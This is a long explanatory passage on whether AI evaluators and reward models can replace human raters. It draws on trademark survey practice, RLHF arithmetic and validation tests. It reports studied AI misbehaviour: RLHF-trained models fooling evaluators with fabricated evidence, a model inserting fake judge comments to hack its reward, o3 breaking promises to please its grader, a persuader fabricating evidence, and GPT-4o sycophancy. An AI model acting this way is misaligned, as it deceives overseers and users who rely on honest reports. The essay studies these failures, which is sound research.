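Raters give choices and the reward model gives scores, so the second step needs a rule that connects them. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Xu and Ashley also used to rank trademarks by distinctiveness. In the form given by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, if two answers have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

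P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Equal rewards give 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. Solving for the difference gives

*r*₁ − *r*₂ = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose 100 people compare a fluent but wrong answer to a medical question with a clumsy but correct one, and 60 choose the wrong one. A reward model fitted perfectly to these choices scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That difference converts back to 60 percent, so the model reproduces the raters' judgments exactly. A trademark expert would want a simulated respondent that accurate.

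If a developer has the system write both answers and keep the one with the higher reward, it will keep the fluent but wrong answer every time, even though only 60 percent of raters preferred it. Recruiting a million raters instead of 100 would not help if 60 percent of them still preferred that answer.

In the third step, developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If *β* is the strength of the penalty, the best the trained model can do is to multiply its original odds of giving the first answer by

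e^((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/*β*).

A model that originally gave the two answers equally often would give the wrong one 60 percent of the time at *β* = 1 and 98 percent of the time at *β* = 0.1. The penalty limits how far the model moves towards the raters' mistake, but the model still moves towards it.

The same effect helps the developer when most raters are right. If 60 percent had preferred the correct answer, training could have produced a model that nearly always gave it. RLHF therefore does well unless most people make the same mistake.

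### Prompted evaluators and AI feedback

Many AI evaluators are general-purpose language models rather than reward models. A developer gives the model criteria and asks it to apply them to another model's output. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites early work in which strong models agreed with people's preferences in general chat more than 80 percent of the time. It also lists known biases: the order of two answers can affect the verdict, and models tend to favour their own writing, perhaps because it looks familiar.

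Developers can also train models on such verdicts, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea and describes training an assistant to be less harmful using a short list of written principles and no human labels of harm. Developers can change the principles without collecting new ratings. The principles also replace raters' personal opinions with an explicit standard, much as the detailed guidelines did in Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment. But the evaluator still has to judge what counts as harmful in a particular case, and its training, which often includes earlier human ratings, shapes that judgment.

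Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models and prompted language models share people's preferences. They had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, vaguer, more list-like, more flattering or more full of jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people, four reward models and three prompted models judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, a model's preference conflicted with the human majority's on 39.4 percent of pairs. The prompted models chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

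The arithmetic above explains some of the apparent exaggeration. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters chose an answer with a list over one without 65.5 percent of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the models did so 89.5 percent of the time. A reward model that had learned the raters' rate perfectly would score the list higher every time if it detected no other difference between the answers. People also mostly agreed with the reward models about lists. The models failed more clearly on jargon. Raters in the training data had chosen the answer with jargon only 54.4 percent of the time, yet the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the rewritten pairs. Reward models can therefore add new errors to those they copy from raters. Further training on examples that penalised these features reduced the average conflict only to 32.5 percent.

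### What is so and what a person would believe

A more fundamental worry is that an evaluator might represent the truth internally and still report what a person would think. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, people judge the predicted video, and the system carries out a plan that looks good to them. But a plan may look good because it includes tampering with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must represent the tampering, even though people watching the video couldn't see it.

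As a remedy, developers could add a reporter, a part that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and train it on simple cases where people know the answer. Christiano and colleagues note that two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" puts the system's information into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, which is when a correct answer matters most.

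Mistakes in the training labels would favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 videos and get 20 wrong, the direct translator loses marks on those 20, while the human simulator copies the mistakes and gets a perfect score.

This thought experiment doesn't show which reporter would result from training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) discusses a reason for optimism. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and strong models trained on a weaker model's labels have sometimes corrected the weaker model's errors. If the 20 wrong labels were typing slips, a model might ignore them, because no simple rule would reproduce them. But if people got all 20 wrong because the picture looked normal, "trust the picture" is an easy rule to learn. Raters' preference for fluent answers is a systematic error like this one.

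A trademark survey has to count shoppers' mistakes, so the human simulator is the better reporter for it. Passing a test against confusion surveys would show that a model can predict people's false beliefs, as a human simulator must, but not that it reports those beliefs when someone asks for the truth.

One proposal for favouring the direct translator, from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the system has information that the video doesn't reveal. But a human simulator could also earn this reward by using the system's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the possibilities a person would consider, which would make its answers more varied but no more truthful.

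Others try to find correct answers in a model's internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews experiments in which simple classifiers did this for models whose outputs were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method, which had worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. But it did little better than guessing on a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF.

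Harris and colleagues trained a small model to check one-digit sums, with a reward that gave credit for agreeing with users' wrong answers. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. In the final test, the prompt described an evaluator that was not suggestible at all, a description that had not appeared in training. The model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without these descriptions. In three of the nine training runs, the model still habitually agreed with users' wrong answers. The method also requires developers to know how unreliable each rating is, which is easy for sums but hard for questions that people get wrong without noticing.

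### When approval becomes the target

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF, which trains a model for human approval, makes its wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. For both tasks, the researchers knew the correct verdicts. They compared outputs from before and after RLHF without telling the evaluators which were which.

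| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but they learned to invent better evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

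The programming reward imitated the raters well. In a pilot study, students had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The reward's correlation with a student's verdict was 0.59, compared with 0.63 for another student's verdict and 0.49 for actual correctness. By the usual measure of agreement, the reward could nearly have replaced a rater, but training on it produced programs that fooled raters more often.

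When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. So the problem was mainly what the reward measured, not reinforcement learning itself. These were small models from 2023, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

Later work found similar behaviour in other settings. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), one model plays a prosecutor and another a juror, and the prosecutor's reward depends almost entirely on how far the juror moves towards a guilty verdict. Training made the prosecutor use more dishonest strategies, including fabricating evidence, especially when the juror was hard to persuade.

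OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in a released product. In April 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had begun to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of its main reward. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but it is a poor guide to whether the answer was good for them.

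### When the evaluator is another model

An AI evaluator may also have weaknesses that people lack. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model read each solution eight times, voting each time on whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

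Accuracy and reward rose together until accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent, after which accuracy fell while reward kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments posing as the judge's own. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A mathematician marking the same solutions would probably have found the inserted comments strange, so the AI judge doesn't seem to have copied this weakness from people.

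The judge was still useful for a while. It could solve only 66.7 percent of the problems on its own, so it had helped train a model better than itself. But a developer without the correct answers would not have known when to stop training.

Adding a critic, a method called debate, delayed the decline. The model also learned to argue against its own solutions before the judge voted. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level, while training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. The critic therefore closed about 45 percent of the accuracy gap between training on the AI judge's votes and training on the correct answers. The critic needed a word limit because without one it won nearly every time by writing at length.

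In principle, a model can learn behaviour that earns high rewards without reasoning about what its grader will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model deliberately acts on its beliefs about what the grader will reward. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other stated the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

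| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed its developers wanted the opposite. The tendency to side with the grader grew during training across 14 sets of coding tasks, though not equally on every task. A model like this would look honest under an honest grader, so ordinary testing might not distinguish it from a model that values honesty.

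The difference between the two copies measures the effect of the belief. Højmark and colleagues conveyed the grader's preference through documents rather than stating it in the prompt, because a model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

The grader in the documents was automated, not an imitation of a human rater. Replacing raters with automatic checks may therefore give a model a more accurate target but still leave it optimizing mainly for the score.

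### Can weaker models stand in for human judges?

Researchers also use AI evaluators to study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, a field called scalable oversight. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models in place of human judges because human experiments are slow. It compared debate, in which two models defended opposite answers, with "consultancy", in which one model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. A third group of judges answered without help.

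Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine tasks. They did clearly better with debate than when answering alone only on tasks where the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. Results on the other tasks were mixed. When a consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges were just as convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. The researchers named the lack of human judges as a limitation.

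Two later studies included people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge fact-checked claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. This supports the finding that debate helps judges more than consultancy does.

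Model judges without personas scored 69.8 percent after debate, almost exactly the human figure. But similar averages don't show that people and models misjudged the same claims. Models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5 percent. Rahman and colleagues see this as promising for oversight, and they may be right. But these models matched the overall accuracy of the people they were imitating less closely than models without personas did.

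*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 507 participants in total. The researchers chose little-known scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the basic debate experiment.

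| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told to hold a false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |

Of the first four changes, only those for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. The models' answers were mostly correct before the debate, which left little to correct, although the paper's title makes the contrast sound like a difference in open-mindedness. When Claude was told to hold a false belief, it became even less accurate after being given the other side's arguments, so the instruction didn't make it a better stand-in for a mistaken person. Personas in opinion surveys often have a similar fault, exaggerating the views mentioned in their descriptions.

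In both the human studies and the model study, debate worked better than hearing from one unreliable adviser. The benefit of debate over judging alone was larger in the human studies. A researcher who tested only models would have ranked the two methods correctly but probably underestimated how much debate helps people.

### Agreement with raters can hide errors

Some studies have reported that AI evaluators match or beat human raters, but the comparison is easy to get wrong. Researchers often measure how often an evaluator agrees with the raters' combined verdict, then compare that figure with how often two individual raters agree. Suppose each rater is right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, independently of the others. Two raters then agree 68 percent of the time, while the majority verdict of five raters is right 94 percent of the time. An evaluator exactly as accurate as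 one rater would agree with that verdict 77 percent of the time, and so would appear to beat the raters by 9 points.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compares people and models against a matched standard. Human raters outperform the AI judges overall on all three benchmarks it examines. The earlier impression that models did better on disputed items could have come from mismatched comparisons or from how researchers selected the items.

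An evaluator can also agree closely with people and still fail at its job. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested models as checkers of BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be more acceptable than the other. Models that had to choose a sentence agreed with the majority of human judges on 93.7 to 95.3 percent of pairs, compared with 93.4 percent for a panel of five people. But a panel of three such models flagged only 1.7 percent of pairs as faulty when 5.5 percent were, so it must have missed at least two-thirds of the faulty pairs. A simulated shopper that always answers "not confused" would likewise miss every case of confusion, even if it agreed with most human shoppers.

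### Training on expert labels and checkable answers

An AI evaluator can learn from tests or known answers instead of imitating hurried or untrained people. Wen and colleagues' human evaluators misjudged more than 40 percent of the answers about passages and 31 percent of the programs, even before the model was trained with RLHF. Running a problem's full set of tests, 34 on average, is quicker than asking a student to write two or three, and much harder to fool. Math problems with known final answers offer a similar advantage. When Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a model to judge solutions, it learned to classify the solutions accurately. It improved much more slowly when it had to convince a weaker judge of the truth, which suggests that the weaker judge was partly responsible.

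Proofs are harder to check than final answers. The reward has to account for the whole argument, because a correct conclusion can follow from faulty reasoning (*ProofVerifier*, 2026). For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), mathematicians scored proofs as 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The model trained to evaluate proofs earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. *ProofVerifier* cuts the cost of labeling proofs more than 12-fold by having several models label them and people audit the results.

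The best of these systems can be very reliable in what they accept. In *QED* (2026), an AI system attempted to prove research-level results, and a prompted AI verifier accepted 17 of 214 attempts. Specialists in the relevant fields reviewed all 17 and found them correct. With so few acceptances, the true share of accepted proofs that are wrong could still be as high as about 16 percent. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected attempts were sound. A strict verifier may suit publishing proofs, but it would give a biased estimate of how many proofs are correct. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found its automatic grader a reasonable proxy for experts but not yet a perfect substitute, and relied on human experts for its main results.

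An evaluator trained on expert labels learns the experts' mistakes instead of those of less skilled raters. If it is trained on mathematicians' scores, it may miss whatever mathematicians miss, but mathematicians miss much less in a proof than a student with ten minutes would. Expert labels help less where experts disagree or can't check the work, as may happen when AI systems produce results that no one fully understands. In those cases, developers have to hope that an evaluator trained on work people can check will also give truthful answers about work they can't. Christiano and colleagues described this risk with their SmartVault example.

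## What evidence should justify replacing human raters with an AI evaluator?

A developer who replaces human raters with an AI evaluator claims, much like an expert who presents a confusion survey, that one set of answers can represent the judgment of a larger group. Opposing lawyers have standard questions for challenging the expert's claim, and a version of each applies to AI evaluators.

| Question about a confusion survey | Question about an AI evaluator |
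|---|---|
| Did the expert sample the right universe? | Whose judgment does the evaluator imitate? |
| Did a control group see the same product without the disputed feature? | Do verdicts stay the same on matched outputs that differ only in an irrelevant feature, such as length or tone? |
| Were the questions leading? | Do verdicts depend on the wording of the evaluator's prompt? |
| Could respondents answer "don't know"? | Could raters mark more than one answer as reasonable? |
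| Did respondents answer independently? | Do the evaluators on a panel make different mistakes? |
| Could the opposing expert examine the method? | Can an outside auditor examine the prompts and data? |

### The alternative annotator test

An AI evaluator should be tested against the group whose judgment it is supposed to imitate. Matching three online workers might justify using it in place of a fourth, but not in place of a doctor.

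Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a pass-or-fail test that compares an AI evaluator with human raters. It requires at least three people and a random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, though a strict version may need 150.

1. The developer sets one rater aside.
2. For each item, the developer checks how well the evaluator agrees with the remaining raters, and how well the absent rater agrees with them.
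3. The developer counts the share of items on which the evaluator does at least as well as the absent rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the evaluator. Ties count for both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the evaluator's share is higher than the rater's share minus a margin, *ε*.
5. The developer repeats this for every rater and corrects for running several tests. The evaluator passes if it wins against at least half of them.

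The margin allows for the higher cost of human raters. Calderon and colleagues use 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts.

Suppose that on 100 answers the evaluator is closer to the other raters 15 times, the absent rater is closer 20 times, and they tie 65 times. Counting ties for both, the evaluator scores 80 percent and the absent rater 85, a gap of 5 points with a standard error of about 6. The evaluator wins if the absent rater is an expert, because the gap is significantly less than the 20-point margin used for experts, but not if the rater is a crowd worker, for whom the margin is 10 points. The test is therefore most lenient where developers would otherwise pay for experts, which is often where mistakes matter most. As with confusion surveys, the size of error that would change a decision seems a better basis for the margin.

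Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten tasks, with no examples in the prompt. Two models could not read images, so only four attempted the last two tasks.

| Task | Human raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | None |
| Rating summaries written by models | 3 experts | None |
| Rating chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini |
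| Rating the quality of prompts | 13 skilled | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini |
| Answering questions about climate articles | 4 skilled | All but Mistral |
| Naming how two words are related | 8 crowd workers | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | All but Mistral |
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | All six |
| Scoring photographs of skin lesions | 6 skilled | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini |
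| Describing abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | Gemini 1.5 Flash |

No model passed either of the first two tasks, which are typical work for an AI evaluator. But failing doesn't prove that a model is worse than the raters, because the sample may be too small to show that the model is good enough.

The test also requires the same people to rate every item, which large projects rarely arrange. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) avoid this by drawing three human ratings per item and replacing one at random with the model's. The model passes if there is clear evidence that the replacement increases disagreement by no more than a tenth. The researchers tested 18 newer models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and none passed on hate speech or persuasiveness. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets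 with at least one of the prompts tried.

One image dataset had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the evaluators that passed were also accurate. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. However, people were 94 percent accurate on these images, so agreeing with them was a good guide to the correct labels.

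Passing the test means little when human raters hardly agree with one another. Omar and colleagues measure agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a model that answers at random replaces one of three people, two of the three pairs agree only at chance, so average agreement falls by about two-thirds. When human agreement is 0.3, it falls by 0.2, far more than the 0.07 the test allows. When human agreement is 0.1, it falls by only 0.067 and the test allows 0.09, so a random model could pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot safety ratings, human agreement was 0.20.

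Passing the test also doesn't show that the evaluator represents everyone in the rater population. In simulations where a larger and a smaller group of raters held different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. A developer who cares about both groups can test the model against each separately, but this requires at least three ratings per item from each group.

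### Matched outputs and prompts

To test whether an evaluator favours long answers, a developer can show it short and long versions of the same answers in separate sessions. If it approves 60 percent of the short versions and 70 percent of the long ones, length accounts for 10 points. Net confusion isolates the effect of a brand name in the same way. The long versions must not contain extra information, or the comparison will mix the effects of length and content, just as a control lamp with a different shape mixes the effects of brand name and shape.

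Bharadwaj and colleagues ran this kind of test with rewritten answers, and the AI evaluators often disagreed with people about jargon and flattery. The order of the answers also affects verdicts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models choose the better answer in each of 1,000 pairs. All nine favoured the answer labelled A, although the prompt warned them against this. Rerunning each pair with the labels swapped would show how many verdicts depend on order.

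Changing an evaluator's prompt can greatly change how it compares with human raters. When four rated examples were added to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini went from beating none of the raters of summaries to beating 77 percent of them on average, in samples of 100 items. For GPT-4o on the emotional support task, the same change reduced the average from 55 percent to 3 percent. Calderon and colleagues also found that asking models to reason step by step often made them perform worse.

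A developer can make a model more likely to pass by trying several prompts and reporting the best result. When Omar and colleagues counted a model as passing if it passed with any of up to five prompting methods, the number of passes rose from 71 to 95. Some of the extra passes may be real improvements and others luck.

### When several answers are reasonable

Raters often have to answer "yes" or "no" when both seem defensible. For example, whether a comment is toxic may depend on whether the writer was joking. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single rater may accept both answers.

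Suppose raters consider 30 of 100 comments clearly toxic, 50 clearly harmless, and 20 open to either reading. When they have to choose, they answer "not toxic" for all 20. Evaluator A also rates those 20 as open to either reading but answers "toxic" when it has to choose. Evaluator B rates all 20 as clearly harmless and also wrongly rates 5 of the clearly toxic comments as harmless.

B agrees with the raters' forced choices on 95 comments, compared with 80 for A. But A would work better for a developer who wants to remove every comment that could reasonably count as toxic. There are 50 such comments, and A would find all of them, while B would find only 25.

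More forced-choice ratings would not reveal the mistake. If *a* is the share of raters who accept only "yes", *b* the share who accept both answers, and *q* the chance that someone who accepts both picks "yes", then the share answering "yes" is

*a* + *qb*.

If 35 percent of raters pick "yes", it may be that 35 percent accept only "yes" and nobody accepts both answers, in which case 35 percent find "yes" reasonable. But the same result could occur if 20 percent accept only "yes" and another 30 percent accept both, with half of those picking "yes". Then 50 percent find "yes" reasonable.

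Guerdan and colleagues compared nine models on 11 rating tasks and found that choosing an evaluator by forced-choice agreement could select one that performed up to 31 percent worse than the one their own method chose. In an earlier version of the analysis, with eight models, the best evaluator of toxicity ranked second to last on forced choices. The models gave both forced choices and all the answers they would accept, but the human data included only forced choices, so the researchers calculated what people would have accepted under a range of assumptions. The study shows that the ranking can reverse, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

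The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters clearly when to use it. Otherwise, raters can mark every answer they find reasonable. A developer who already has forced choices can collect both kinds of answer on about 100 items, which worked almost as well in these experiments as having both for the whole dataset. A "don't know" option in a trademark survey serves a related purpose, but it records a lack of knowledge, while a rater who accepts both answers may understand the comment fully.

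### Evaluators that share mistakes

Developers know that models tend to favour their own writing, so they often use a different model as the evaluator. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) shows that this may not be enough. Nine models, which were not shown the right answers, judged whether 39 models had answered difficult questions correctly. The researchers also gave all the models a multiple-choice version to measure how similar their mistakes were.

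Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the measure has to allow for that. If two models are each 90 percent accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If the observed figure is *c* and the figure expected by chance is *e*, the basic measure of similarity is

(*c* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

Two such models that match on 91 percent of questions would score 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this score by also considering how much probability the models assign to each wrong answer.

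Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because good judges resemble other good models, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One large Qwen model accepted 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51 percent compared with 41). This is likely because judges miss mistakes they would have made themselves. The researchers also report that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve.

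Shared mistakes also limit what a panel of evaluators can add. If *k* evaluators make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. Kohli's nine models came from seven developers and had an average correlation of 0.39 when judging how pairs of sentences were related, so they were worth 2.2 votes. However many models like these a developer added, the panel could never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Bang and colleagues found the same problem when they combined models to predict surveys.

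When all nine models gave the same answer, it differed from the majority answer of 100 people 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if the models' errors had been independent. Some of these items were ambiguous, but the nine models were again worth only two independent votes on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the figure, and having the models reason first made their errors slightly more alike.

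Human raters also share mistakes, though apparently less often. Kohli estimates that ten human raters would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same sentences. That estimate draws ratings at random for each item, so it leaves out any habits that particular raters share across items. A real panel of ten might therefore be worth less.

Diversity among the models helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops, and estimates that together they were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than a new prompt. That panel beat each of its members, whereas Kohli's panel was clearly worse than its best member on three of four datasets. A developer therefore has to measure a panel's accuracy instead of assuming that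 more votes improve it.

### What an outside auditor needs

An opposing expert needs a survey's questionnaire and responses to recode the answers or point out that a question was leading. Similarly, an auditor of an AI evaluator would need the instructions to raters, each person's ratings, every prompt the developer tried, and the evaluator's rating of each item. Average scores are not enough because they don't show whether two models made the same mistakes.

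Calderon and colleagues recommend disclosing who the raters were, how well they agreed and why the developer chose a particular margin. Otherwise, a developer could make an evaluator look good by comparing it with careless raters. They write that almost all the models passed on skin lesions, but their published results show that only two of four did. Readers can catch this discrepancy because the paper reports each model's results. None of these studies measures how many faults an outside auditor would find, so the case for auditing rests more on experience with courts than on experiments with evaluators.

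### Why validation expires under training

An expert's survey in a trademark case covers the package in dispute, and it no longer applies if the company redesigns that package. Evidence that an AI evaluator agrees with human raters has the same limit. When developers train a model to earn the evaluator's approval, the model's outputs keep changing, and they shift towards those the evaluator wrongly approves.

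Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that always earns the evaluator's highest score. A validation sample of 100 answers has a 90 percent chance of missing the trick (0.999¹⁰⁰). If the developer then has the model write 1,000 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will contain the trick about 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Validation can therefore be accurate for the answers it covers and still miss a rare error that affects most of the answers the developer keeps.

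In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a good validation result from the start of training would not have predicted that the model would learn to fool its judge.

The developer therefore has to repeat the validation on the model's current outputs. Three people rating 100 answers at each of 20 points in training would produce 6,000 ratings, which a large developer could afford. But the raters must be harder to fool than the evaluator. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training also made people accept more wrong answers, so hurried raters and the evaluator could keep agreeing while both got worse. Experts with enough time, or problems with known answers, would be a better check. The developer should keep some of those problems out of every training decision, because repeatedly choosing the version that does best on a check gradually optimizes the model for that check too.

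Models are less likely to learn to exploit an evaluator that is used only after training, but its validation can still go out of date when new models make different kinds of mistakes.

### When raters are wrong or can't judge

A court wants to know what buyers believe, even if they are mistaken. Some AI evaluations also measure people's reactions, such as whether users will find an answer rude. But safety evaluations are usually meant to determine whether an answer is actually dangerous, and for that purpose the alternative annotator test can reject an accurate evaluator because it disagrees with mistaken human raters.

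If three raters all accept the same 20 dangerous answers out of 100 and judge the other 80 correctly, an evaluator that gets all 100 right will tie with each rater on 80 answers and lose on 20. That puts it 20 points behind, so it fails even with the margin for experts. An evaluator that copies the raters' mistakes ties on every answer and passes. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that bias shared by people and a model limits every test that relies on human ratings.

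Calderon and colleagues also propose a variant that compares both the evaluator and ordinary raters with a single expert. This variant is better suited to safety, provided the expert is reliable and the ordinary raters are not so inaccurate that any evaluator would outperform them.

Defenders of AI evaluators can fairly reply that human raters are inconsistent, expensive and sometimes unable to judge the work at all. But Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that models' scores also vary between runs, sometimes so much that they are almost arbitrary, so inconsistency doesn't clearly favour either side. Averaging several runs reduces that variation but not the errors that every run shares.

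The argument from cost is stronger. In 49 of the 71 passes that Omar and colleagues recorded with the standard prompt, replacing a person with the model increased agreement among the raters. For those tasks, hiring another person from the same pool would probably have wasted money.

If people can't judge the work, their ratings can't serve as the standard for testing an AI evaluator, but their failure isn't evidence that the evaluator can do better. A developer could compare the two by inserting a subtle bug into half of 200 working programs, then having the evaluator and experienced programmers look for the bugs. If the evaluator caught 80 of the 100 bugs and the programmers caught 50, with equally few false alarms, the developer would have a good reason to prefer the evaluator for finding bugs of that kind. The test would be less informative about bugs that a more capable model might introduce,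 because someone had to know how to write the test bugs.
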